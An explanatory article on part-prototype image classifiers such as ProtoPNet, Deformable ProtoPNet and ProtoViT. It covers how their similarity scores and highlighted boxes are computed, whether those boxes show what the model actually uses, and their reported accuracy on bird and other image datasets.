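# Part prototypes in image classifiers: where they look, and whether the highlighted region is what the model uses

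## What is a part prototype, and how is its region drawn on the image?

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. Given a photograph of a woodpecker, it computes how closely one area resembles the head of a particular woodpecker in its training set and how closely another resembles a wing, then adds these similarities into a score for the species. It makes these comparisons using stored part prototypes, each a learned vector (a list of numbers) that represents a patch of a training image. The user sees the training patch and the matching region of the new photograph side by side, usually with a box around each.

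Most models of this kind descend from the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* as an alternative to the usual practice of training a network first and explaining it afterwards. Later that year, one of the coauthors, Rudin (2018), criticised that practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. She was especially critical of saliency maps, which colour the pixels that most affect a network's output. In her example, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same. Such maps show where the network is sensitive, but not how it uses those pixels.

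A prototype is supposed to explain why an area of the image counts as evidence, which is that it resembles a stored patch. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists prototype models as one of five families of networks that produce the explanation and the prediction in the same computation. In ProtoPNet, the similarity scores are clearly part of that computation. Whether the boxes are too is harder to determine and depends on details of how the network works.

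The standard test set is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Telling the species apart often depends on a detail such as a wing bar or a patch of colour on the head, so the task suits a model that compares parts. CUB also includes an outline of each bird, a bounding box, and the positions of 15 body parts such as the beak, the nape and the left wing. ProtoPNet does not train on the part positions, but researchers can use them afterwards to check where in the image its prototypes match.

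### From photograph to class score

The first component is the backbone, the network that turns an image into a grid of vectors before any comparison. Chen and colleagues used the convolutional layers of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks already trained on the ImageNet image collection, and added two small layers that set the length of the output vectors. The backbone turns a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.

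Since 224 divided by 7 is 32, each cell lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its vector also depends on pixels outside that square. Every convolutional layer mixes in a little information from neighbouring cells, and this mixing accumulates with depth. The set of all pixels that can affect a cell is its receptive field, which in a deep backbone may be the whole image.

Next come the prototypes. Each one is a vector of the same length as a cell's vector, and each belongs to one class. Chen and colleagues gave every class ten, which makes 2,000 for CUB. The network measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 cells, then turns every distance into a similarity score:

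s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that avoids numerical overflow when the distance reaches zero (*This Looks Like Those*, 2023). With ε at 0.0001 and natural logarithms, a perfect match scores 9.21 and a squared distance of 10 scores about 0.1. The score never goes below zero, so a poor match contributes almost nothing instead of counting against the class. Among good matches, the score is quite sensitive to distance, and halving an already small d² adds nearly 0.7.

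In Chen and colleagues' illustration, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar bird. By the formula, those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

The 49 scores for one prototype, laid out in their 7 by 7 grid, form its similarity map. The network keeps only the largest score, a step called max pooling, so the prototype's contribution to the decision comes from the single cell that matches it best. The cell's position doesn't affect the class score, so a head in the top left corner counts as much as a head in the middle.

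For each class, the last layer multiplies each prototype's maximum score by a weight and adds up the results. A final normalisation (softmax) turns the 200 totals, called logits, into probabilities. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, a head prototype scores 6.499 and a wing prototype scores 4.392, and both scores go into the total for that species.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) still describes the whole family of models by the same three parts, a backbone, a prototype layer and a weighted sum. The similarity formula has changed more, for reasons related to accuracy.

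### Training, and how a vector gets a picture

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which they may repeat.

The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent. The quantity to minimise is the ordinary classification loss plus two further terms, each with its own weight:

Cluster loss = the average, over training images, of the smallest d² between any cell of the image and any prototype of the image's own class

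Separation loss = minus the average, over training images, of the smallest d² between any cell of the image and any prototype of another class

Lowering the cluster loss pulls at least one cell of every woodpecker photograph towards a woodpecker prototype, while lowering the separation loss pushes all of its cells away from the sparrow prototypes. Throughout this stage, the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. A cell too close to a sparrow prototype therefore lowers the photograph's "woodpecker" score, so the backbone has to learn vectors that keep woodpecker cells away from sparrow prototypes.

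These losses contain no term for heads or wings, or for where in the image a match occurs, and the only labels are the species names. If a prototype ends up matching heads, that is because matching heads happens to be a good way to reduce the losses. The cluster loss is low as long as one cell lies near one prototype of the right class.

After this stage, each prototype is a vector with no image attached. An earlier model by some of the same researchers, in which each prototype stood for a whole image, used a decoder to turn the vector into an image. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. Their second stage, projection, solves this problem. For each prototype, it searches every cell of every training image of the same class for the nearest vector and replaces the prototype with it. The prototype is then identical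 to the vector of a known cell in a known photograph, so there is a real image to show for it. When the network runs on that photograph, the distance between the prototype and that cell is zero, and the prototype gets the highest score the formula allows.

Moving 2,000 vectors after training could of course wreck the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that it will not do so for confident predictions, provided that the moves are small compared with the distances between prototypes and their matches, and that each prototype's nearest cell stays the same. The proof also assumes a simplified last layer, with weights of 1 and 0. Under these conditions the total for the correct class falls by at most

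Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the total for any wrong class rises by at most as much. Here m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the prototypes may move. The prediction survives if the top two classes are at least 2Δ apart. With ten prototypes per class, Δ lies between about 6.9 and 8.1 whatever the value of δ, so the guarantee needs a lead of some 14 to 16 points. That is a lot, though not absurd when one good match is worth 4 to 6. For closer calls the theorem offers no protection, and projection may well cost some accuracy.

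The third stage adjusts the last layer's weights while the prototypes and the backbone stay fixed. A penalty pushes the negative weights, which start at −0.5, towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid arguments such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker", which are harder for a user to follow than arguments from resemblance.

Projection justifies showing a real training photograph beside the new one. But it ties the prototype only to a cell, so the model's makers also need a drawing method to choose which pixels of the training photograph to cut out and display.

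### Accuracy on CUB

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same backbones trained as ordinary classifiers, using photographs cropped to the bird. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
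| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

So the prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and didn't lower it at all on the VGG backbones. Adding the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. On full photographs, with the background left in, three networks individually reached 72.7% to 75.7%, and their combination reached 80.8%.

These accuracies may be slightly too high. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found that the original code had no separate validation set and used accuracy on the test images to influence training. They came near the published accuracies but could not reproduce them. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) got only 70.2% from ProtoPNet on cropped CUB images. This does not refute the original result,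 because they used a different backbone (ResNet-50) and data split, and said beforehand that they expected their set-up to lower performance.

In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) kept the original architecture but replaced the distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. With systematic tuning of the training settings, this change produced the best accuracy then reported for prototype models on CUB. One of their models reaches 86.2% on uncropped photographs with 253 prototypes instead of 2,000. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues found that the same replacement improved accuracy in five different prototype architectures. The logarithmic score is therefore no longer the obvious choice. The change matters less for the boxes,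 because a cosine model also produces a grid of similarities, and the boxes are drawn from that grid.

### Drawing the box

The original method first upsamples the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the image, using bicubic interpolation to fill in the values between cells with a smooth curve. Laying the result over the photograph in colour gives the heat map. The method then finds the pixels whose upsampled values reach the map's 95th percentile (the top 5 per cent) and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them all. Both the heat map and the rectangle count as the highlighted region, the area a user sees as the place of the match. The same procedure, run on the training photograph that supplied the prototype, produces the picture of the prototype, so both images in a "this looks like that" explanation depend on it.

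A small example shows all the steps at once. Suppose a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels goes through a ProtoPNet, and one species has a head prototype whose best match is in the second row and fifth column of the feature map, with d² = 0.1. A wing prototype of the same species has its best match elsewhere, with d² = 1. Taking ε = 0.0001 again:

- head: log(1.1 / 0.1001) = 2.40
- wing: log(2 / 1.0001) = 0.69

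A tenfold difference in squared distance becomes a difference of about three and a half times in score. With weights of 1, the two prototypes together add 3.09 to their species' total, and the other eight add the scores of their own best matches. If nothing else changed, 3.09 points would multiply the odds of this species against any other by about 22. With the first-stage weight of −0.5, the same two matches would subtract 1.55 from every other species' total. After the third stage, they subtract little or nothing.

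For the head, the best cell lines up with pixels 129 to 160 across and 33 to 64 down, a square of 1,024 pixels, or about 2 per cent of the image. The box encloses the top 5 per cent of the stretched map, which is 2,509 pixels, or nearly two and a half cells. If these pixels form one round spot centred on the best cell, the spot is about 57 pixels wide, and the box runs from roughly 116 to 172 across and from 20 to 76 down. It extends into the neighbouring cells on every side, although the score of 2.40 came only from the best cell.

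The box's size depends little on the size of the part the prototype matches, because the percentile fixes how many pixels the box must enclose. If each map has a single round peak, a prototype that matches a tiny mark on the beak gets a box about as large as one that matches a whole wing. The size changes mainly when the map has more than one peak. If two distant cells score almost equally well, the rectangle has to stretch across both and everything between them. Carmichael and colleagues point out that this can make the box land on badly wrong parts of the image.

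The threshold is also relative to each map. Every map has a top 5 per cent, so a prototype gets a box even when it matches nothing in the picture. If a prototype of a woodpecker's head is applied to a photograph of a lorry, the box will fall somewhere on the lorry, and only the score will show that the prototype doesn't match.

Papers differ in the percentile they use to draw the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, use the 90th and attribute it to Chen and colleagues, whose own text gives the 95th. For the round spot above, using the 90th instead of the 95th widens the box from 57 to 80 pixels and about doubles its area. This difference alone can change whether something counts as inside the box, so checking the percentile helps when comparing two studies. ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet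 that replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, sets every cell except the best one to zero before stretching the map, which at least removes the problem of two peaks. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) describe this method in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

The smoothness of the heat map can also mislead. Its 50,176 values, one per pixel, are all interpolated from 49 numbers. The fine gradations around a bird's eye therefore come from the interpolation formula, not from measurements of individual pixels.

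All these variants rely on the assumption that a cell's place in the grid corresponds to a place in the photograph. Chen and colleagues correctly say that the map preserves the spatial arrangement of the backbone's output, but their paper gives no argument that positions in that output correspond to positions in the image. The network computes its decision from the maxima and the weighted sum, without mapping cells back to pixels, so deleting the drawing code would not change any prediction.

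### Three readings of the box

Someone who sees a box round a woodpecker's head, next to a picture of another woodpecker's head, may conclude at least three different things.

The claim that the best match lies inside the box is about the similarity map. The method comes closer to guaranteeing this claim than any other, because it draws the box around the map's highest values. However, the location is only precise to one grid cell, or 32 pixels, and when a box covers two peaks, the user can't tell from it which one supplied the score.

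The box can be taken to mean that the prototype's score depends on the pixels inside it. If that is true, changing those pixels should change the score, and changing pixels outside the box should not. The pixels whose change would alter the score form the dependence region. This region lies within the receptive field of the cells that compete for the maximum, and may be much smaller. The drawing method never computes it. Sacha and colleagues observe that users nonetheless tend to take the highlighted region for the receptive field, which is understandable because the display is meant to show what the decision is based on.

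If the highlighted region shows the part the prototype stands for, a "head prototype" should also pick out heads in other images, and for the reason a person would expect. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They looked up the training and test patches nearest to several prototypes. For one prototype, the patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, they were the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They say that this holds generally, and that the exceptions are mostly background prototypes, which can be removed automatically. But they chose these examples for display and don't count how often the pattern holds, and the training losses do not enforce it.

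Training only loosely ties the closeness of two patches' vectors to how alike the patches look to a person, and two later papers show how the two might differ. *PIP-Net* (2023), which introduced a rival prototype model of the same name, gives a clip-art example in which two children are happy if the picture contains either a sun or a dog. Because ProtoPNet's training pulls all pictures of one class towards the same prototypes, the model could learn a single prototype that stands for both the sun and the dog. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports the opposite failure, in which ordinary JPEG compression that a person would hardly notice can sharply lower the similarity between patches that still look alike.

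None of the three claims implies the others. For example, a prototype's region could cover the head in every CUB photograph while much of its score comes from the tail.

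## How can the patches of one prototype move to fit an object?

A prototype can be a single vector or a small block of vectors, for instance 3 by 3, that stands for nine neighbouring cells of a training photograph. The network slides the block across the feature map of a new photograph, compares each of the nine vectors with the cell underneath it, and adds up the results. A block can describe things that one cell can't, such as an eye with a beak beside it. But the block is rigid, so if the bird in the new photograph has turned its head, the beak lies in a different direction from the eye, and the vector for the beak lands on the background.

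*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) lets the vectors of a block move. A deformable prototype consists of several parts, each a single vector. For every photograph, the network works out how far to shift each part from its regular place in the block, and this shift is called an offset. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, lists offsets among the proposed remedies for prototypes whose pictures leave their meaning unclear. Nine small boxes show the user each piece separately, whereas one box round all nine cells may hold an eye, a beak and a good deal of sky.

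Movable parts are older than prototype networks. Deformable part models, object detectors from the late 2000s, described an object as a set of parts that could shift from their usual "anchor" positions. They relied on hand-designed features that summarise edge directions. *Deformable Convolutional Networks* (2017) brought movable positions into networks that learn their own features. An ordinary convolution lays a small grid of weights over the feature map, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and sums the products. The deformable version adds an offset to each grid position, so it samples the map at irregular places. Another convolutional layer predicts these offsets from the same feature map, and training adjusts the weights and offsets together.

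Donnelly and colleagues use almost the same mechanism, but replace the grid of weights with a prototype. They also make each part correspond to a patch of a training photograph that a person can look at, and give every vector a fixed length so that the sum measures angle.

### The score as a sum over parts

Suppose the centre of the prototype lies at row a and column b of the feature map. The similarity there is

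g(a, b) = Σ p(m, n) · z(a + m + Δ₁, b + n + Δ₂)

The sum is over the parts. p(m, n) is the part whose regular place is m rows and n columns from the centre, z is the photograph's feature vector at the position in brackets, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are that part's offsets, and the dot is the dot product. If both offsets are zero for every part, this is the rigid prototype again. The network computes g for every possible centre and keeps the largest value.

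A dot product grows with the lengths of the two vectors and with how closely their directions agree. To remove the effect of length, the network scales every part and every feature vector to length 1/√ρ, where ρ is the number of parts. The dot product of a part and a feature vector is then 1/ρ times the cosine of the angle between them, and the whole score is the mean of the ρ cosines, between −1 and 1. (The paper's text equates each part's contribution with the full cosine, omitting the division by ρ.) With these lengths, the score also equals one minus half the squared distance between the prototype and the matched features, so it still measures closeness, as ProtoPNet's score did.

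A prototype's score is the sum of its parts' scores, so limits on the score of each part set limits on the score of the prototype, as Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond L₂*. A user can also see how much each part contributed.

Two convolutional layers read the feature map and produce the offsets. For every centre they output two numbers per part, a shift down and a shift across, which makes 18 numbers for a 3 by 3 prototype and 8 for a 2 by 2 one. All prototypes share these offsets, so a head prototype and a tail prototype at the same centre must take the same arrangement. Donnelly and colleagues name this as one of the model's two limitations. Sharing the offsets also means that the photograph alone determines where each part goes. The model makes the comparison afterwards, so a part does not search its surroundings for the best match.

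### An example with four parts

On a feature map of 14 by 14 cells, Donnelly and colleagues spread out the four parts of a 2 by 2 prototype so that each starts one row and one column away from the centre. With ρ = 4, every vector has length 1/2, and a perfectly matching part contributes 1/4.

Let the centre be at row 6, column 5. The upper left part starts at row 5, column 4. If its offsets are 0.5 down and 0.75 to the right, it ends up at (5.5, 4.75). Suppose the four parts, in their shifted places, have these cosines:

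| Part | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Upper right | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Lower left | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Lower right | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The score is 0.80. If the lower right part had stayed in its regular place and its cosine there had been only 0.20, it would have contributed 0.05, and the score would have been 0.70.

To draw the match, the program multiplies positions by 16, the number of pixels per cell (224 / 14). The upper left part gets a 16 by 16 pixel box centred at pixel (88, 76), which runs from 80 to 96 down and from 68 to 84 across. This method uses no stretched heat map or percentile, so a box can't extend across two distant peaks.

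The boxes are less exact than they look. Taken literally, the rule centres the box of an unshifted part on the corner of its cell instead of the middle. For some backbones, Donnelly and colleagues interpolated a 7 by 7 map to get their 14 by 14 one, so the finer grid contains no extra measurements. A one-cell box can also be smaller than the dependence region. Cells outside all the boxes can still change the score if the network uses them to predict a shift.

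### Why ordinary interpolation fails

There is no cell at (5.5, 4.75), so the network must compute a feature vector from the four cells around it. Bilinear interpolation, which deformable convolutions use, averages the vectors of these cells, giving nearer cells more weight. Cells (5, 4) and (6, 4) get a weight of 0.125 each, and (5, 5) and (6, 5) get 0.375 each.

An average of vectors of equal length is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, which would lower the score of a part that landed between unlike cells, however well it matched. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length r, (r, 0) and (0, r), is (r/2, r/2), which has length r/√2, or about 0.71r. A part that pointed in exactly this direction would have a cosine of 1 but would contribute 29 per cent less than it should. With four mutually perpendicular vectors, the length falls by half.

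Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squares of each component and then take the square root. In the same example this gives (r/√2, r/√2), whose length is r. The length is also r in the general case, because the new vector's squared length is the sum of its squared components, which is the weighted average of the four original squared lengths. Each of these is r² and the weights add up to 1, so the average is r².

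The square root loses minus signs, so the method makes sense only for features that are never negative. Many backbones end with a step called ReLU, which ensures this by replacing negative numbers with zero. But ReLU can also produce a vector of all zeros, which has no direction and can't be scaled to length r. The network therefore appends a small constant, 0.00001, to every vector before scaling it.

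### Training the parts

Training follows ProtoPNet's three stages, but it uses cosine similarity instead of distance, and two of the losses are new. The offset layers stay frozen for about the first ten epochs (passes through the training images) so that the prototypes have time to stabilize before they begin to move.

The first is a margin. During training, the network subtracts 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees, from the angle between a photograph's features and each prototype of a wrong species. A true angle of 60 degrees has a cosine of 0.50, but the loss is computed with 0.58. Wrong species therefore seem more similar to the photograph than they are, and the backbone has to widen the angles to their prototypes to compensate. The margin is not applied at test time, but the extra separation remains.

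The second, the orthogonality loss, discourages the parts of a deformable prototype from duplicating each other, which Donnelly and colleagues observed often. Because the parts can move, two of them can land on the same cell, and the score then counts the same evidence twice. The loss takes the dot product of every pair of parts within a species and adds up the squares, so it is lowest when all the parts are perpendicular. A species with ten 2 by 2 prototypes has 40 parts and therefore 780 pairs. Perpendicular parts can't both match one cell well, because the squares of their cosines with any single vector add up to at most 1. If one part has a cosine of 0.9 with a cell, the other can have at most 0.44.

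No term in the training loss limits how far a part can move or encourages the parts of a prototype to belong to the same feature of the bird. Projection provides some cohesion because it replaces all the parts of a prototype at once with the most similar arrangement of features in a single training photograph, at fractional positions if necessary. A user therefore never sees a prototype that combines one woodpecker's eye with another's beak.

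Donnelly and colleagues report, as a limitation, that some matched parts do not look alike. There are also many parts to check, since a species with six 3 by 3 prototypes has 54, each with one box in the training photograph and another in the new one. Narayanan and Bergen (2024) warn in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* that the added constraints may make training harder and the explanations harder for people to read.

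### Does movement improve accuracy?

On full CUB photographs, including the background, a single Deformable ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone classified 86.4% of the test images correctly. Five combined Deformable ProtoPNets reached 87.8%. Earlier, a single ProtoTree had reached 82.2% and three combined TesNets had reached 83.5%. TesNet is a descendant of ProtoPNet that already used cosines.

To see how much of this comes from the movement, Donnelly and colleagues also trained versions of their model with the offsets switched off. The figures below are percentages of CUB test images classified correctly.

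| Backbone | 3 by 3, rigid | 3 by 3, deformable | 2 by 2, rigid | 2 by 2, deformable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

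The highest-scoring model gets 86.4% with or without deformation. Its lead over the other rows probably comes more from its backbone, a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. The other backbones were pretrained on the more general ImageNet. Among them, ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, reaches only 79.6%.

Deformation clearly helps only the 3 by 3 prototypes on the two VGG backbones, where it adds 5.9 and 4.3 points. On both backbones, though, the rigid 2 by 2 prototypes score higher than the deformable 3 by 3 ones, so the offsets seem to compensate for a block that was too large or too dense. This comparison is imperfect because the 2 by 2 models have ten prototypes per species and the 3 by 3 models have six. In all other cases, deformation changes the score by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. CUB has 5,794 test images,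 so 0.4 points is about 23 images, and the table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

Results on Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds, show the same pattern. Deformation raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.9% with VGG-19 but did not change it with ResNet-152 or DenseNet-161. The way the feature maps were produced may explain the difference. Donnelly and colleagues obtained the 14 by 14 grid either by removing a final pooling step, which VGG networks have, or by interpolating a coarser grid. Neighbouring cells in an interpolated grid are very similar, so a part gains little by moving between them. Donnelly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

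The two new losses have small effects as well. With 2 by 2 deformable prototypes on the ResNet-50, adding the margin alone raises accuracy from 86.1% to 86.4%. Adding the orthogonality loss alone lowers it to 85.2%, and adding both gives 86.4%.

Willard and colleagues, including Donnelly and Barnett, later made a fairer comparison. They used cosine similarity for both rigid and deformable prototypes and gave both the same computing budget for tuning. When they chose the best models using separate validation images, the rigid version was more accurate on five of six backbones, including ResNet-50 (86.4% to 85.5%) and DenseNet-161 (80.7% to 79.1%). The deformable version led by 0.2 points on VGG-16. They attribute much of Deformable ProtoPNet's original advantage to cosine similarity. Deformable models have more settings to tune and took longer to reach their best accuracy, so a larger budget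 might close the gap. They also lost slightly less accuracy between validation and test images (0.9 points against 1.3). Still, these results give little evidence that movable parts make a classifier more accurate.

The deformable models also scored lower than models with rigid prototypes on a combined measure of prototype quality, which averages how steadily prototypes stay on one body part, how well they resist noise, and how few of them the model needs. With ResNet-50 tuned for accuracy, the deformable models scored 39.6 out of 100 and the rigid models scored 67.6. Part of the measure lowers the score of any model with more parts, but for equal numbers of prototypes this penalty is a few points at most.

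Any case for deformable prototypes therefore has to rest on the explanation they give, in which small boxes follow the bird's pose and show a person which piece of the prototype matched which part of the bird. This explanation works only if the pieces form something recognisable.

### Choosing patches in a vision transformer

ProtoViT, which Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, selects among existing patches instead of predicting offsets. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, turns each square into a vector called a token, and mixes information between all the tokens through attention. The transformers in this study produce 14 by 14 tokens for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Ma and colleagues argue that offsets do not suit vision transformers, because fractional positions assume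 a continuous map and a transformer outputs separate tokens.

Each ProtoViT prototype has four parts. To match them to a photograph, the network works as follows:

1. It computes the cosine between every part and every token.
2. It picks the pair with the highest cosine, matches them, and removes both from the competition.
3. It hides all tokens more than one position away from the token it has just picked, counting diagonal neighbours as one position away.
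4. It repeats the last two steps until every part has a token.

The prototype's score is the sum of the four cosines. The choice of patches depends on the prototype's own vectors, so two prototypes can take different arrangements in the same place. This removes the first limitation of the offset method. The four patches can form a square, an L or a line. But the score doesn't depend on which part lies where, so the only remaining constraint on shape is that the patches must touch.

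This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best pair at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss the best overall assignment. Suppose part A has cosines of 0.90 with token x and 0.85 with its neighbour y, while part B has 0.80 with x and 0.30 with y. The procedure matches A with x and then B with y, for a total of 1.20. Matching A with y and B with x would give a total of 1.65.

Ma and colleagues also reverse one of the aims of Deformable ProtoPNet, whose orthogonality loss makes the parts of a prototype different from each other. Their coherence loss makes the parts similar by penalising the gap between the two least similar parts of each prototype. They do this because they want all four parts to show one feature, such as the feet, whereas Donnelly and colleagues wanted each part to show something different so that the prototype captures context. Duplicate parts are less of a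 danger in ProtoViT because no two parts can take the same token. ProtoViT still has an orthogonality loss, but it compares whole prototypes.

Some features need fewer than four patches, so each part has a learned switch that starts on and lets the model drop parts that don't resemble the rest. The model learns these switches in an extra training stage before projection, then rounds each one to on or off for all photographs. It also rescales the sum so that a prototype with three remaining parts can still reach the maximum of 4.

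Ma and colleagues' examples show what the constraints prevent. Without the rule about neighbouring tokens, a prototype for the beak of a least tern matched partly with the bird's feet, which are also thin, and a prototype for the red feet of a pigeon guillemot included their reflection in the water. Without the coherence loss, one prototype for the myrtle warbler mixed wing and belly. Using both constraints lowered accuracy on CUB by about 0.2 points, from 85.54% to 85.37%. That seems a small loss, although a few chosen pictures can't show how often such mix-ups occur.

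On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoViT was more accurate than the plain transformers it builds on. It reached 85.4% with the DeiT-Small backbone, against 84.3% for the transformer alone, and 85.8% with CaiT-XXS, against 84.0%. Accuracy hardly changed with five or six parts per prototype. These results don't show that flexible patches caused the gain, because every version in the ablation study uses the greedy matching and none has a rigid 2 by 2 block. Subtracting the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image, from every patch token affected accuracy more than either constraint did, and accuracy fell to 84.1% without it.

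A newer model, *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), is about as accurate as ProtoViT without movable parts. It compares each token with single vectors from a fixed, learned vocabulary. With DeiT-Small, its reported accuracy on CUB is 85.2%, compared with 85.4% for ProtoViT.

ProtoViT outlines the exact square patches whose tokens matched the prototype, without stretching a similarity map over the image. But attention has already mixed information from the whole image into those tokens, so the outlines show which patches the model selected, not necessarily all the parts of the image that affected the match.

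### Parts that can decline to match

All these models fix the maximum number of parts in advance, and each remaining part has to match something in every photograph, even if the feature it represents isn't visible. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. The task is to tell male from female mountain gazelles in camera-trap photographs. Males have long, ringed horns and heavier necks, but a gazelle in profile may show only one horn.

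Their prototypes are sets of 4 to 12 vectors, with no grid and no rule about neighbours. The backbone is DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained without labels, and it stays unchanged throughout. Before training, a program keeps the 30 per cent of tokens in each photograph that the backbone's attention marks as most important, which mostly fall on the animal, and groups similar ones together. It then condenses the groups from all photographs into 96 and starts each prototype from a real group, so the images determine the prototype's size. Both sexes share the same 96 prototypes.

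The network assigns all the parts of a prototype to tokens at the same time, instead of using greedy matching. It gives each part a weight on every token, with nearly all of the weight on the token that the part matches best. It then divides each weight by the total weight of all parts on that token, and rescales each part's weights to add up to 1. In the example of parts A and B, B stays on token x and about two thirds of A's weight moves to y, which is close to the better assignment. Two parts can still share a token if there is no good alternative, as may happen when the gazelle is far away and its head fills one square.

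A gate then decides how much each part takes part at all:

gate = sigmoid((best cosine − α) / 0.1)

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and α is a learned threshold that starts at 0.2. At that value, a part whose best cosine in the photograph is 0.5 keeps 95 per cent of its weight, and one whose best cosine is 0.1 keeps 27 per cent. The prototype's score is the average over all parts, including those with low weights. A missing horn therefore lowers the score, unlike a part that ProtoViT has permanently dropped, and suppressing parts that are hard to match doesn't raise the average.

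On 240 test images from cameras not used in training, set prototypes reached a macro-F1 of 0.878. (F1 for males combines the share of animals labelled male that are male with the share of males that are labelled male, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for both sexes.) A version with one vector per prototype reached 0.838. The best earlier prototype model in the comparison reached 0.754, but most of that gap must come from DINOv3, since a plain linear classifier on the same features reached 0.891.

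The four-point accuracy gain over single vectors is suggestive, but it amounts to about nine photographs. It may also come partly from the extra vectors, since a bank of sets contains several times as many as a bank of 96 single ones. The study did not test a rigid block with the same number of parts, which would have isolated the effect of free arrangement.

Another drawback is that the patches shown to explain a prototype may differ from the vectors the model uses. The prototypes begin as real patches, but training changes their vectors, and the procedure doesn't project them back onto real patches afterwards. The displayed image is the training image that activates the prototype most strongly. Ma and colleagues raise this objection against several earlier transformer models, whose prototypes could be arbitrarily far from the nearest training patch.

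Boneh Shitrit and colleagues ranked the prototypes by how often each contributed most to a decision, leaving out those that hardly ever did. The three lowest-ranked prototypes matched habitat instead of gazelles. When the researchers removed these three and briefly retrained the model, macro-F1 fell only from 0.878 to 0.874. They conclude that the model bases its decisions on anatomy. The small drop shows that the model can classify almost as well without those three prototypes, but the tokens on the animal may still carry information about the background, because attention mixes the two before the tokens are compared with any prototype.

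## How can a prototype be made to count only in certain places?

ProtoPNet keeps only a prototype's highest score across the image, so a red beak counts equally wherever it appears. This is an advantage for bird photographs, because the bird's position in the frame varies.

*This Looks Like That There* (Barnes, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) argues for prototypes that take position into account, because the same pattern can mean different things in different parts of an image. Each pixel on a weather map, for example, stands for a fixed place on Earth. A forecaster who knows only that there is low pressure somewhere on the map can't say where it will rain, and warm surface water indicates a strong El Niño only if it lies in the equatorial east Pacific. The paper adds that some tasks, such as identifying cloud types in satellite images, don't need position. Its network, ProtoLNet, is a ProtoPNet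 with one extra component.

### A grid of weights for each prototype

The extra component is a location grid, which has a weight for every cell of the similarity map. Each prototype has its own. The network multiplies the similarity map by the grid, cell by cell, and takes the maximum of the products:

scaled score = max over cells of (weight × similarity)

Training adjusts the grids together with the prototypes. The weights must not be negative, so the network learns an exponent g for each cell and computes the weight as e to the power g. Every exponent starts at 0, so every weight starts at 1 and training begins with an ordinary ProtoPNet. An exponent of 0.69 doubles a cell's score, and one of −2.3 cuts it to a tenth.

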